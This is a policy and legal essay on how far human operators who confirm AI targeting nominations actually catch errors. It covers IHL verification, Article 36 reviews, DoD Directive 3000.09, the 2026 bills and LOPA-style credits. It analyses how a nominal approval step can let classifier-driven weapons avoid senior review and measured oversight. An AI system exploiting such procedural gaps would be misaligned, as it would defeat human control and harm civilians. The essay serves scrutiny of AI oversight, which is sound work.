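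According to *+972 Magazine*, operators of Lavender checked that the person was male. That check adds a fact, but Sari notes that under the US law of war manual, being a man of military age is not enough on its own to justify an attack. If the report is accurate, nearly all of the additional basis for attack came from the machine's rating.

Commanders and lawyers do most of the legal characterization before the operator sees anything. They decide, for example, that missile launchers are lawful targets, and the operator applies their decision. The operator can still notice an exception, such as a surrendering soldier, if the picture shows it, but often it won't. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective when the unit moves elsewhere. The building may look the same from above after the move.

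A confirming operator can contribute most to individuation. Sari points out that deciding rocket launchers are lawful targets does not settle whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. An operator can answer that question by looking at the vehicle just before the weapon's release, but not by approving a name for a target list. Under both the Danish and Norwegian manuals, a place on an approved list is not enough. Norway requires troops who lose sight of a person to identify that person again.

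Sari cites the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof's observation that even a formal identification may rest on a single intelligence source that gives no information about the target's legal status. Wolf recalls the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, in which the attackers mistook the embassy for a different building rather than misjudging whether an embassy was a lawful target. A reviewer therefore needs to know what the operator compares, and with what, before counting the approval as individuation.

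#### Judging reliability without the error rate

Reliability assessment is the hardest part to credit to an operator. The US manual lists it first among feasible precautions, as a review of the accuracy and reliability of the information behind a target. When an operator confirms a nomination, that information includes the classifier's label, which the operator can't judge without knowing how often such labels are wrong.

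Most of the classifier's launcher labels in the drone survey were wrong, even though it correctly ignored 98 per cent of other vehicles. An operator who has heard only the 98 per cent figure will trust those labels far too much. An operator who knows the local wrong-nomination rate would assume that a labelled vehicle is probably something else and look for evidence that it is a launcher.

The operator's screen also doesn't show most of what makes a classifier unreliable. Buchan notes that developers can't always explain why a neural network reaches a result, so a good test record may be due more to luck than to sound design. The training data may not resemble the place where forces use the system, and software that keeps learning after its tests may start to behave differently. An enemy can also alter an object so that the software misclassifies it, for example by identifying a school bus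 as a military transport. An operator might recognise the bus but couldn't see a gap in the training data.

People other than the operator can assess reliability. Sari describes the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area, compares radar signals with a stored library and dives on a match without human confirmation. People decide before launch how certain a match must be, and the weapon applies that threshold. In a system with confirmation, testers could likewise measure the classifier's performance, set its threshold and give operators an error rate for the area. Verification might then be adequate as a whole, but the reviewer should attribute the reliability assessment to the testers. Treating the operator's key press as a further assessment of reliability would count the testers' work twice.

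An operator who isn't given an error rate may still reject many wrong nominations by recognising trucks. The reviewer can count those rejections, but can't infer from an approval that anyone has weighed the reliability of the label.

### When a good operator makes a better classifier unnecessary

Wolf's analysis of precautions with decision-support systems helps show how much credit the law might allow for operator confirmation. For Wolf, the first precaution is to establish how often the software's chosen features lead it to nominate civilians as targets. The next questions are whether the software and its operators together distinguish well enough to meet the law's minimum standard, and whether some further feasible measure would reduce the errors. A system can meet the minimum with its operators' help and still need a better classifier, because the duty is to do *everything* feasible.

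Wolf considers a precaution feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantages. Wolf gives the example of a change that would halve the software's errors but delay its use and take more computing time. The change has a much greater humanitarian benefit if two nominations in ten are wrong than if one in 100 is.

Wolf doesn't work out how the operator affects this comparison, but an example shows the effect. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 nominations are wrong and an upgrade would halve that number. The upgrade prevents 10 wrong engagements if operators approve 10 per cent of wrong nominations, and 80 if they approve 80 per cent. An operator who rejects more of the wrong nominations therefore reduces the benefit of a better classifier, and may make the upgrade legally unnecessary if it is costly enough.

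This is probably the soundest legal basis for a credit, but overestimating the operator can seriously distort the result. A reviewer who assumes a miss rate of 10 per cent when the real one is 80 per cent will value the upgrade at an eighth of its true benefit and may wrongly excuse the programme from making it. The argument also does not excuse neglecting low-cost improvements. If a week's retraining would prevent even ten wrong engagements, the presence of a competent operator is a poor reason to skip it.

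Wolf gives no formula for the weighing, and treats it as separate from the test of proportionality, which bans attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm. The operator's check also has military disadvantages, because it takes time and leads people to reject some real targets. A reviewer could therefore find that a stricter classifier is the precaution with the smaller military disadvantage, and that the programme has relied on its operators for work that software could do better.

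Sari applies similar reasoning to the choice between people and machines. If people can verify a target with more confidence than the machine, the duty calls for their involvement, other things being equal. If the delay from involving them would destroy the military advantage, Sari would let the machine do all the verification, provided it can meet the required standard of certainty.

The ICRC disagrees. In a 2026 paper that Sari discusses, it accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks but holds that people must decide whether an attack is lawful. Sari replies that the technical and legal tasks can't be cleanly separated, because matching a sensor reading to a profile at a set level of confidence is already part of verification. Sari also argues that the ICRC's position implies that every autonomous weapon is unlawful, which the ICRC itself doesn't claim.

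The outcome of this dispute determines whether the law requires an operator, but has less effect on how much credit a reviewer can give for one. On Sari's approach, the credit should match how much the operator improves verification. The ICRC wants human judgement that takes account of the particular context, which an operator can hardly exercise with five seconds and a labelled picture. Neither position supports a standard credit just because a person approves.

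### Whether anyone reviews decision-support software

All of this assumes that a lawyer reviews the classifier. If the classifier is part of a separate targeting application, whether a lawyer reviews it depends partly on the country. Article 36 covers "means" of warfare as well as weapons, and Buchan adopts a definition of means that includes equipment with a direct impact on a force's offensive capability. That definition covers software that helps to find targets, but not navigation software.

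Buchan would therefore require a review of Lavender and of two other Israeli systems, Where's Daddy?, which tracks people to their homes, and Gospel, which proposes buildings as targets, even though people make the final decisions. On this reading, a state bound by Article 36 can't avoid the review by adding an operator. It must also review surveillance software built for the police once it decides to put that software to military use. But Israel, whose systems are Buchan's main examples, has not joined the protocol, so Article 36 does not bind it.

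The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so the question there is whether the software is an integral part of one. Buchan treats the whole of Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, as a weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from identifying an incoming rocket to intercepting it. A required human approval arguably breaks such a chain. If so, it might take the classifier out of legal review altogether, rather than only adding a credit to its accuracy assessment. A US reviewer could object that the attack depends on the classifier with or without an approval step.

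In United Nations negotiations on autonomous weapons, an approval that catches no errors could also change which rules apply. The draft text of June 2026 excludes systems for which people determine the specific target. Some delegations fear that a person who approves the machine's proposals without scrutiny could keep a system outside the definition, and Sari considers the concern valid.

### Approval on condition that operators have time

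A reviewer may approve a weapon with conditions. Lawand advises reviewers to attach conditions when a weapon is lawful only in some situations, and to have them written into the rules of engagement or operating procedures. Australia's guide lets a reviewer find a weapon generally lawful subject to "employment considerations". Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that can distinguish combatants from civilians at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse in other conditions. The reviewer could approve it with a checklist of when commanders may use it.

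A reviewer also seems able to set conditions on the operator's work. The reviewer might approve the launcher classifier only if operators have at least a minute for each nomination, see the unlabelled image first and have a radar image to compare with it. The reviewer could also limit the approval to areas where tests have established the wrong-nomination rate. Such conditions would partly answer the objection that procedures are easy to change, because a unit that abandoned them would be using the weapon outside its legal approval.

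Buchan comes close to proposing this. If technical experts can't show that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure, reviewers may have to restrict it to defence or to stable environments, or require direct human control throughout its use. If those measures are inadequate, reviewers may conclude that forces can't lawfully use the system. But an operator who approves every nomination could satisfy a requirement that specifies only human control. Buchan gives no example of a legal approval that sets the operators' pace or the information they must see, and because states usually keep their reviews secret, outsiders can't tell whether any such approval exists.

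A condition that sets a minimum time for each nomination would also be hard to keep. Five operators who spend a minute on each nomination can check 300 an hour. If the software produces 600 an hour, the commander has to find five more operators, leave half of the nominations unexamined or break the condition. The reviewer can predict this problem by comparing the expected number of nominations with the planned staff. If there are too few operators, a minute per nomination isn't the expected use, even if the procedure requires it.

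Giving operators a minute to confirm a target does not guarantee that they will catch a particular share of errors. They may use the time well at the start of a shift and badly at the end. A condition that specifies time and information is easy to inspect, but the reviewer still needs evidence that operators working under those conditions catch enough errors.

If a unit later cuts the minute to five seconds, it is unclear whether anyone must review the weapon again. In 2016 the British defence ministry stated that any change in a system's use or capability would lead to further review, which seems to include shortening the time. Buchan would require a new review only after a material change. Turning defensive cyber software into a tool that pursues attackers onto their own networks would qualify, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. A cut that raises the operator miss rate from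 20 to 80 per cent looks material, but a unit that doesn't measure the rate won't know it has risen.

Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life. Buchan doesn't think Article 36 requires continuous review, but reports that participants in a 2023 expert meeting thought users and their lawyers needed to understand the conditions under which a reviewer had assessed an autonomous weapon. Otherwise, an officer who shortens the checking time may not know that the weapon's approval depended on it.

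### The commander's duty at each attack

The law requires commanders to verify their targets at each attack, whatever the reviewer assumed. A programme that wants a generous credit can cite this duty to argue that the review matters less than it seems. Sari shows that the duty applies to the particular person or object and lasts until the attack begins. The ICRC adds that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own. In Dragomir Milošević's case, the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal refused to treat attacks as lawful on the basis of the general character of the areas they hit. By the same logic, a legal approval based on a wrong-engagement share of 3 per cent would not excuse a commander who attacked the vehicle on the screen despite having good reason to think it was a drilling truck.

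The duty can also fall on the operator. Under the British manual, it depends on whether a person has discretion over how to carry out the attack, so it may apply to anyone from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative. An operator who is free to reject a nomination appears to have some of that discretion.

But a commander's duty can't make up for a careless review, because the duty covers only what is feasible. An operator with five seconds and one labelled picture may do everything feasible and still approve the attack on the truck. The officers who planned the operation may be at fault if they could have allowed more time. The committee that examined NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct their forces to use the available technical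 means to identify targets. But commanders can only use means that exist. If the screen can't show a second source and nobody has measured the classifier's errors, a commander is unlikely to fix either problem during a campaign. The reviewer saw the system earlier, when the programme could still have changed it.

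## Policies that define human judgment by procedure

Military policies on autonomous weapons commonly require human judgment over the use of force, and a programme can cite its operator approval step as proof that it complies. If the requirement is procedural, the programme complies by carrying out that step, even if its operators approve every wrong nomination. To meet a performance requirement, it must reach a measured result, such as an operator miss rate below 20 per cent. Procedural compliance alone therefore can't justify crediting operator confirmation in an accuracy assessment.

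The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the original in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A revised version took effect in January 2023.

### What the directive requires

The directive's central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A screen with clear video, a radar image and a reject key allows an operator to exercise judgment, even if the operator approves every nomination within two seconds.

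The directive doesn't define "appropriate levels". Just Security reports that no agreed definition exists, and that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations called the phrase deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the environment.

The directive is more specific about the operator's screen, which must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The stated purpose is to help operators make informed decisions about targets. But an operator could know that the camera and data link are working without knowing that most launcher labels in the area are wrong. The directive also calls for data sources that relevant personnel can audit, but it doesn't require a second source for the operator to compare with the first.

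The testing duties apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Programmes must verify hardware and software and run realistic trials against adversaries who adapt. They must retest after changes and watch for new conditions that require more testing. The military departments must also certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate judgment.

One provision comes close to a performance requirement. It has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for the performance of autonomy in weapons. The directive gives no figures, and the thresholds concern the machine. They could still be useful, because a classifier that had to meet a threshold without an operator's help would need no credit for operator confirmation. But a programme could also argue for a lower threshold because a person approves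 each attack, and the directive would not require it to measure how many errors that person misses.

### How an approval step changes the category

An autonomous weapon, in the directive's terms, can select and engage targets without further input once someone has activated it. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, which means that a person can intervene and stop an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The same launcher classifier can therefore face different levels of review:

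| How a nomination leads to an attack | Category | Do senior officials have to approve the system? |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon attacks without further input | Autonomous | Yes |
| The weapon attacks unless an operator stops it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, with exceptions for some defensive weapons that attack only equipment |
| The weapon attacks only after an operator approves | Semi-autonomous | No |
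| A separate application recommends the target, and people order an attack with another weapon | Outside the directive, if the application is not a weapon system | No |

Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank them and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select. If a classifier mislabels a well-drilling truck as a launcher and puts it at the top of a list, the operator who presses the approval key has selected the target. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon doesn't specify how long the operator must look or what the operator must know.

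The directive's wording is more focused on results for homing missiles that find their target after launch. These count as semi-autonomous if forces rely on procedures that "maximize the probability" that the missile's seeker will find only the targets an operator selected. The directive has no equivalent wording about the probability that the operator selected a lawful target.

One approval can also cover several vehicles. A specific target group can be a particular formation of tanks, though not every tank of a certain model. If an operator approves a column of eight vehicles and one is a drilling truck, a single key press approves the truck along with seven valid targets. A miss rate from trials with single vehicles would be of little use in assessing this task. Just Security also describes a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks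 have since scattered. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may search the area for individual tanks that seem to belong to the original group.

#### What a semi-autonomous programme avoids

Autonomous weapons that need senior review must pass it twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

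These officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon's design and the plan for using it account for risks to non-targets. Before the weapon is fielded, they must also verify that the programme has demonstrated that the screen, training and procedures let people exercise appropriate judgment. A substantial change to the algorithms, intended targets or operating environment can require a new review.

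A programme with a required approval step can avoid all of this senior review. If it retrains its launcher classifier to nominate pickup trucks as well, the change needs testing and may need legal review, but the senior officials don't have to examine it. The programme qualifies for this exemption by having the approval step, without having to show that the operator reliably catches the classifier's mistakes. Reliable checking would make the exemption reasonable, since a weapon without that protection deserves closer examination. In effect, the directive credits the operator with catching mistakes without measuring how many are caught, as the software control categories in MIL-STD-882E can also do.

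A semi-autonomous weapon still needs realistic testing, system safety work, trained operators and a legal review. The directive also calls for acquisition guidance under which programmes document why they qualify for the exemption. Commanders may not turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one without the senior approval that the autonomous version would need.

That last safeguard does more to keep the approval step in place than to protect the quality of the approvals. The weapon changes category if a unit removes the step, but it remains semi-autonomous if the unit cuts the time for each nomination from a minute to five seconds. Commanders must use weapons consistently with their testing, training and procedures, so the cut might still breach the directive, but only if those conditions included the full minute.

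The exemption also depends more on how the military intends to use a weapon than on what the weapon can do. Just Security notes that some weapons capable of full autonomy enter service as semi-autonomous ones through doctrine and policy alone. Outsiders can hardly check how officials apply the categories. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through senior review.

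### Whether an approved mistake is an "unintended engagement"

Much of the directive's testing and safety work aims to prevent unintended engagements, which the glossary defines as attacks on people or things that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets". If an operator approves an attack on a drilling truck that the classifier has labelled a launcher, it isn't obvious whether the attack fits this definition.

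The definition of a mishap in MIL-STD-882E is ambiguous in the same way. On a narrow reading, the attack was intended, because the operator identified that vehicle for engagement, which is how the directive defines target selection. On a broader reading, it was unintended, because nobody meant to target a drilling truck.

The broader reading fits the text better because the definition mentions commanders as well as operators, and a commander who authorised attacks on launchers did not intend to attack drilling trucks. The directive also lists decoys among the causes of failure, and a decoy often works by leading someone to attack it on purpose.

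The narrow reading would also let a programme eliminate unintended engagements simply by adding an operator who approves everything. A strike on the truck would be unintended if the weapon mistook it for a launcher and fired on its own, but intended if an operator glanced at the screen and pressed a key first. If a trial included 100 wrong nominations and operators approved 60 of them, testers would record 60 unintended engagements under the broader reading and none under the narrow one.

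The directive does not specify which reading is correct. A programme seeking credit for its operators should count all 60 errors, whatever the definition requires, because the operators were supposed to stop them.

### The case against procedural oversight

Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes to guide the development and use of these weapons, but considered the directive an inadequate response to their ethical, legal, accountability and security risks. Even a thorough written process can leave open whether the operator is able to recognise a mistake.

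In a 2022 paper, Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. People mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and the promise of oversight makes faulty algorithms seem acceptable. Most of these policies concern civilian decisions, but the second flaw closely resembles giving a weapon unearned credit for operator confirmation. An agency that would have rejected an algorithm for its error rate adopts it because a person will check the results, and nobody tests how well that person checks them.

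Green would require an agency to produce evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before the agency relies on their oversight. For a targeting system, this would turn a procedural requirement into a performance requirement.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist of technology, is more concerned with what happens to the operator afterwards, and coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the operator absorbs the blame and the technology's reputation is protected. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447. In a targeting system, the person who had five seconds and one labelled picture could be blamed for the attack on the truck, while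 the officials who accepted the classifier could cite that person's approval in their own defence.

In one military example, a human step failed to provide control over the Patriot air defence system. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, recounts that after a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army ordered crews to keep launchers on standby so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before any attack. A tactical director later ordered launchers to ready status, meaning only to prepare them, but the order automatically triggered an engagement, which became the second Patriot friendly-fire incident of the war. Someone had taken the required step without knowing or remembering that it would fire the weapon.

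The incident shows that a procedure can fail, but it doesn't show how often procedures fail. It also involved a misunderstanding of the controls, whereas an operator who approves a drilling truck as a target has misread the image. Clearer controls would help with the first kind of mistake but might not help with the second.

### Testing, context and responsibility

Defenders of the directive can reply that it requires much more than a key press. If operational trials use trained operators and realistic scenes, testers will see the operators approve wrong nominations, and a programme could use the results to improve the screen, the training or the classifier. The directive also does not prevent testers from planting known errors and circulating a goal for the miss rate within the department.

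This is a good answer to the claim that the directive is only about approval, but a weaker one to the question of what the approval achieves. A programme can complete the required tests without calculating a miss rate, and it can meet a requirement that the AI be robust "according to design requirements" when those requirements don't mention operators.

*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. Officials acknowledged that the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, did not always adhere closely to the department's guidelines. The office's survey included target recognition projects. The guidelines are separate from the testing duties in Directive 3000.09, so the finding doesn't show that any weapon skipped a required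 trial. But it does suggest that reviewers should ask for the test results rather than assume the tests were done because a rule requires them.

Another reply is that no single standard could suit every weapon. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while an analyst looking at a parked vehicle may have an hour. A rule strict enough for the analyst could leave the ship defenceless, but if it were loosened to suit the ship, it would require too little of the analyst. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 update, told NOTUS that the drafters wanted the text to be adaptable to new technologies.

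This is a strong argument against one maximum miss rate for all weapons. But a department could require each programme to set its own maximum, since the miss rate that a given ceiling allows depends on how often the classifier is wrong. A performance requirement can therefore vary with the context as much as "appropriate levels of human judgment" does, and testers can still check it.

A required approval also has value even if the operator catches few errors. It identifies who made the decision, gives that person authority to refuse, and gives investigators someone to ask about what was on the screen. Elish worries that holding operators responsible is unfair if they had no realistic chance of catching the errors. Responsibility is a good reason to keep the approval, but it doesn't justify crediting the approval in an accuracy assessment.

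Officials sometimes confuse these purposes. A Pentagon official told NOTUS in June 2026 that Directive 3000.09 maintains that a human operator has "always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. The directive's 2023 text doesn't contain the phrase "in the loop", and it provides for weapons that select and engage targets without further human input. A reviewer who relied on the official's summary could credit a weapon with an operator approval step that it doesn't have.

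### The 2026 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive. Public reporting doesn't make clear whether the Pentagon has issued the update or what any new text contains.

The memorandum gives only general instructions for the update. The update should ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and should fit a wider policy of speeding up adoption and removing unnecessary barriers. The same policy calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions, which suggests performance requirements but sets no figure. It mentions human oversight only to criticize competitors for neglecting it.

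Two other provisions could do more to improve measurement. The memorandum calls for standardised methods of testing and evaluating national security AI, due for internal review within 120 days. If those methods covered software and operators together, programmes could compare miss rates measured in the same way. The Pentagon must also review the directive every year, which CSIS describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. These reviews could consider errors found in the field if units record them.

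In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks. Gallego asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations as well as by weapons themselves. Extending the directive to such recommendations would add decision-support software that it does not now cover. Gallego told NOTUS that the defense secretary's office had not yet replied.

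The Pentagon has also revised its targeting doctrine, which may affect decision-support software more directly than the directive does. Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a Russian news site's summary of a Bloomberg report, states that the doctrine foresees a more important role for AI in selecting targets. The headline goes further and says the Pentagon will entrust the choice of targets to AI. A prediction that forces will use more AI is neither a procedural nor a performance requirement. A reviewer would need to know which sources the doctrine requires an approver to check and whether it requires anyone to count the approver's mistakes.

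### The bills in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill for fiscal 2027 on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This requirement is stronger than the directive, under which a weapon only has to *allow* people to exercise judgment. But it would be hard to enforce because, as NOTUS points out, the bill doesn't detail what the judgment would look like.

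The draft's more concrete provisions are mostly procedural. Systems would need human supervision, a way to stop an attack, manual control if something fails, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. The bill would also put the directive's review process into law and have the Pentagon's operational test office check that weapons work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

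A database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses may be the most useful provision for measuring operators. An operator's rejection of an attack on a drilling truck is a near miss. If the database recorded such rejections along with mistaken strikes, it could show how many errors operators catch. It would be far less useful if units reported only crashes and misfires, or if nobody checked afterwards whether approved targets were lawful.

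NOTUS reported in June that the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor. The Senate and the House would have to agree on a text before it could become law.

#### S. 4697

Senator Adam Schiff introduced a more detailed bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697), on June 8, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. The bill covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, rank, recommend or engage targets.

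The bill would designate the highest-ranking commissioned officer with authority over the system as the commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, regardless of how much AI contributed. This partly answers Elish, because responsibility would rest with someone who can change staffing, time limits and procedures. The bill would also require this commander to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force. But a senior officer responsible for hundreds of attacks may never see the picture of the truck, and could meet that requirement by issuing a general order and leaving the actual check to an operator.

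The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if the military doesn't intend them to function autonomously in any mode. Schiff's bill keeps the exemption but requires that the weapons be unable to function that way. A drone that can carry out a whole attack alone but waits for approval because of a procedure might therefore lose the exemption.

The bill's definitions may narrow the exemption further, perhaps by accident. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select *and* engage targets without further input, but the bill's wording is "identify, select, or engage". A launcher classifier identifies targets without human help, so a weapon containing one might count as autonomous even if an operator approves every attack. The bill also lists identifying potential targets among the things a semi-autonomous weapon can do, so its definitions of the two categories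 conflict.

Some of the bill's other provisions would help operators catch errors. Screens would have to show the quality and sufficiency of the data behind a recommendation, in real time or close to it. An operator who sees that a target's file relies on an image several years old has a reason to ask for a new one. Records would also have to include operators' actions, so investigators could count approvals and rejections.

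The bill is weaker on testing the operators themselves. Trials "may" examine how operators respond, to ensure that they have enough time and can reject recommendations, so a programme could leave this out and still comply. Even a programme that included it could show that operators can reject a nomination without showing that they reject the incorrect ones.

The bill's rules for senior review come closest to a performance requirement. Before fielding, officials would have to verify that the system's outcomes are "sufficiently accurate", a test that could cover the software and its operators together. Some defensive weapons would need senior certification that they can distinguish military targets from civilians in cluttered, populated areas. Neither rule applies to weapons still covered by the semi-autonomous exemption. A launcher classifier with an approval step could therefore avoid the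 discrimination test that a defensive weapon in the same city would have to pass.

The bill also requires Pentagon offices to develop benchmarks for the performance of human-machine teams. A benchmark could include the operator miss rate, but the bill doesn't set a score that programmes must reach.

The bill's definition of an unintended engagement would make matters worse. It covers harm to persons or objects that human operators did not intend to target, and drops the directive's reference to commanders. This removes one of the best arguments for counting an approved strike on a misidentified truck as unintended.

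### A five-second minimum

ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it but would have to notify Congress, and some time-critical defensive systems would be exempt.

The group bases the figure on research into situational awareness, a person's understanding of what is happening around them. According to ARI, people need at least about three seconds to form a minimally useful picture, and they benefit from extra time up to about seven. One of the studies it cites tested how quickly drivers of automated cars could take in a traffic scene. Another, from Canada, was about tools for distinguishing friendly forces from enemies. Both tasks differ from deciding whether a blurred vehicle is a launcher or a drilling truck.

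Five seconds is also short by ARI's own reasoning. The group argues that when a crew has ten seconds or less, as in the Patriot incidents, automatic and manual operation no longer differ meaningfully. It calls its proposed minimum the lower limit of what might work and accepts that operators also need training, a screen that shows the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it.

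The West Point experiment is another reason for caution. The cadets had more time than ARI's minimum, but by the rough estimate given earlier, they would still have agreed with almost a third of the machine's errors.

The five-second minimum is numerical but still procedural, because it is based on time rather than errors. An inspector could use a log to confirm that every operator waited five seconds, but not that any of them looked at the picture. A minimum time may still be worth having, since an operator who gets half a second can't do much checking.

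The proposal also leaves some doubt about whether the operator must approve an attack or can only veto it. ARI wants semi-autonomous operation to become the default, which implies that a weapon would not fire without approval. But ARI also describes the five-second window as time to intervene or override, which could mean that the weapon fires if the operator does nothing. If Congress did require approval, more weapons would become semi-autonomous and so be exempt from the directive's senior review, unless Congress changed the exemption too.

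ARI's second proposal, which might give a reviewer more information, would have the Pentagon require a model card and evidence on robustness, oversight and other qualities before awarding a contract. The card would list gaps in the training data, known failures, conditions in which performance is expected to decline and unsuitable uses. It could help an operator or reviewer judge when to distrust a label. The evidence would support a credit only if it also covered how operators perform with the system.

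None of these US rules and proposals sets a maximum operator miss rate:

| Source | Requirement | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Design that allows appropriate human judgment | Procedural |
| Directive 3000.09 | An operator selects each target or specific target group | Procedural |
| Directive 3000.09 | Realistic testing and certified training | Procedural, unless a programme sets a pass mark |
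| Directive 3000.09 | Minimum thresholds for the performance of autonomy | Performance-based, but without a figure and only for the machine |
| June memorandum | Reliable, robust and controllable AI | Performance-based in aim, but without a figure |
| Senate committee draft | People exercise appropriate judgment and systems keep records | Procedural |
| S. 4697 | A designated commander exercises ultimate discretion | Procedural |
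| S. 4697 | "Sufficiently accurate" outcomes before fielding | Performance-based, but without a figure and with an exemption for semi-autonomous weapons |
| Five-second proposal | A minimum time for a human decision | Procedural |

### Other formulas for human judgment

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean supervising an attack as it happens or setting the weapon's limits beforehand, so the policy doesn't always require an operator to approve each target. This requirement by itself is procedural. Britain's later rules on dependable AI add performance targets for the software but set no maximum miss rate for operators.

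In a 2019 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, Australia described a "system of control" made up of many layers, including legal review, design, testing, training and the rules for a particular mission. This avoids placing the whole burden on the one person who gives approval. The approach is also mainly procedural, and having many layers can encourage double counting if each office assumes that another has dealt with the classifier's errors.

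The British campaign group Article 36 has called for a halt to the use of AI to recommend targets. The halt would apply whatever procedure operators followed and however well they judged the recommendations. It would prevent unearned credits completely, but would also rule out a system whose operators had shown in realistic trials that they catch nearly all of its mistakes.

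## When a human check has earned a credit

Chemical and nuclear engineers have long had to decide how much safer a system is with a person there to catch its faults. Their methods include conditions an operator must meet before earning any credit, and estimates of how often checkers fail.

### How chemical plants credit an operator

The fuel depot calculations described earlier used layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, which multiplies how often an accident might begin by the probability that each safeguard fails. Suppose a tank starts to overfill once in ten years, and the operator who should hear an alarm and close a valve fails one time in ten. The tank will then overflow about once in 100 years. Adding an automatic shut-off that also fails one time in ten would reduce that to about once in 1,000 years.

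Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, list four conditions for counting a safeguard in this way. It must be independent of whatever starts the accident and of the other safeguards. It must be able to stop the accident in time. The company must maintain it, which for a person means regular practice, and must validate it with evidence for the claimed failure probability. The company must also document and audit all this.

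An operator who meets the conditions is usually given a failure probability of 0.1. The process safety consultants Bridges and Clark think a probability of about 0.05 is achievable when training, workload, displays and other influences are all at their best, but they would normally round it up to 0.1. More specialised analyses often use 0.01 when the operator has over 40 minutes to respond. Some companies give operators no credit at all, partly because human error is hard to estimate and measure.

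### Weapon confirmation against the four conditions

Independence is probably the hardest condition for a targeting operator to meet. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, explains that if a plant's control system already counts as one safeguard, an operator's response to an alarm from that system can't count as another, because one fault could disable both. A classifier's label raises a similar problem, because it repeats the error the operator is supposed to catch. By this reasoning, an operator who sees only the label and a confidence score should earn no credit. An operator who studies the raw video still shares a camera with the classifier, while one who also has a radar image depends much less on the classifier's data.

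Colleagues may not be independent of each other either. Under Bridges and Clark's rule, if one member of a work group could make the mistake that starts an accident, nobody in that group counts as a safeguard against that accident. Supervisors don't count either, and the rule usually treats operations and maintenance staff as one group, because people who work together come to trust each other. If a targeting cell's analysts enter an outdated building in a database, approval by another member of the cell would earn no credit. A separate group can count only if it shares no staff with the first and has an incentive to find and report mistakes. A unit that judges its operators by how many targets they approve gives them an incentive to overlook mistakes.

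Capability depends largely on time. Bridges wants operators to have at least five minutes to deal with a problem from the control room, or ten if they must go out into the plant, and to finish within half the time left before the accident would happen. Few targeting operators could spend that long on each nomination. But these minimums don't transfer directly, because a plant operator may have to diagnose an unfamiliar fault and then find and close a valve, whereas a targeting operator only has to withhold approval. A weapon programme could instead measure how long a careful check takes and compare that with the time operators will have. It must also establish whether the screen shows enough to reveal the error, since at Minab more time with the outdated records alone would probably not have helped.

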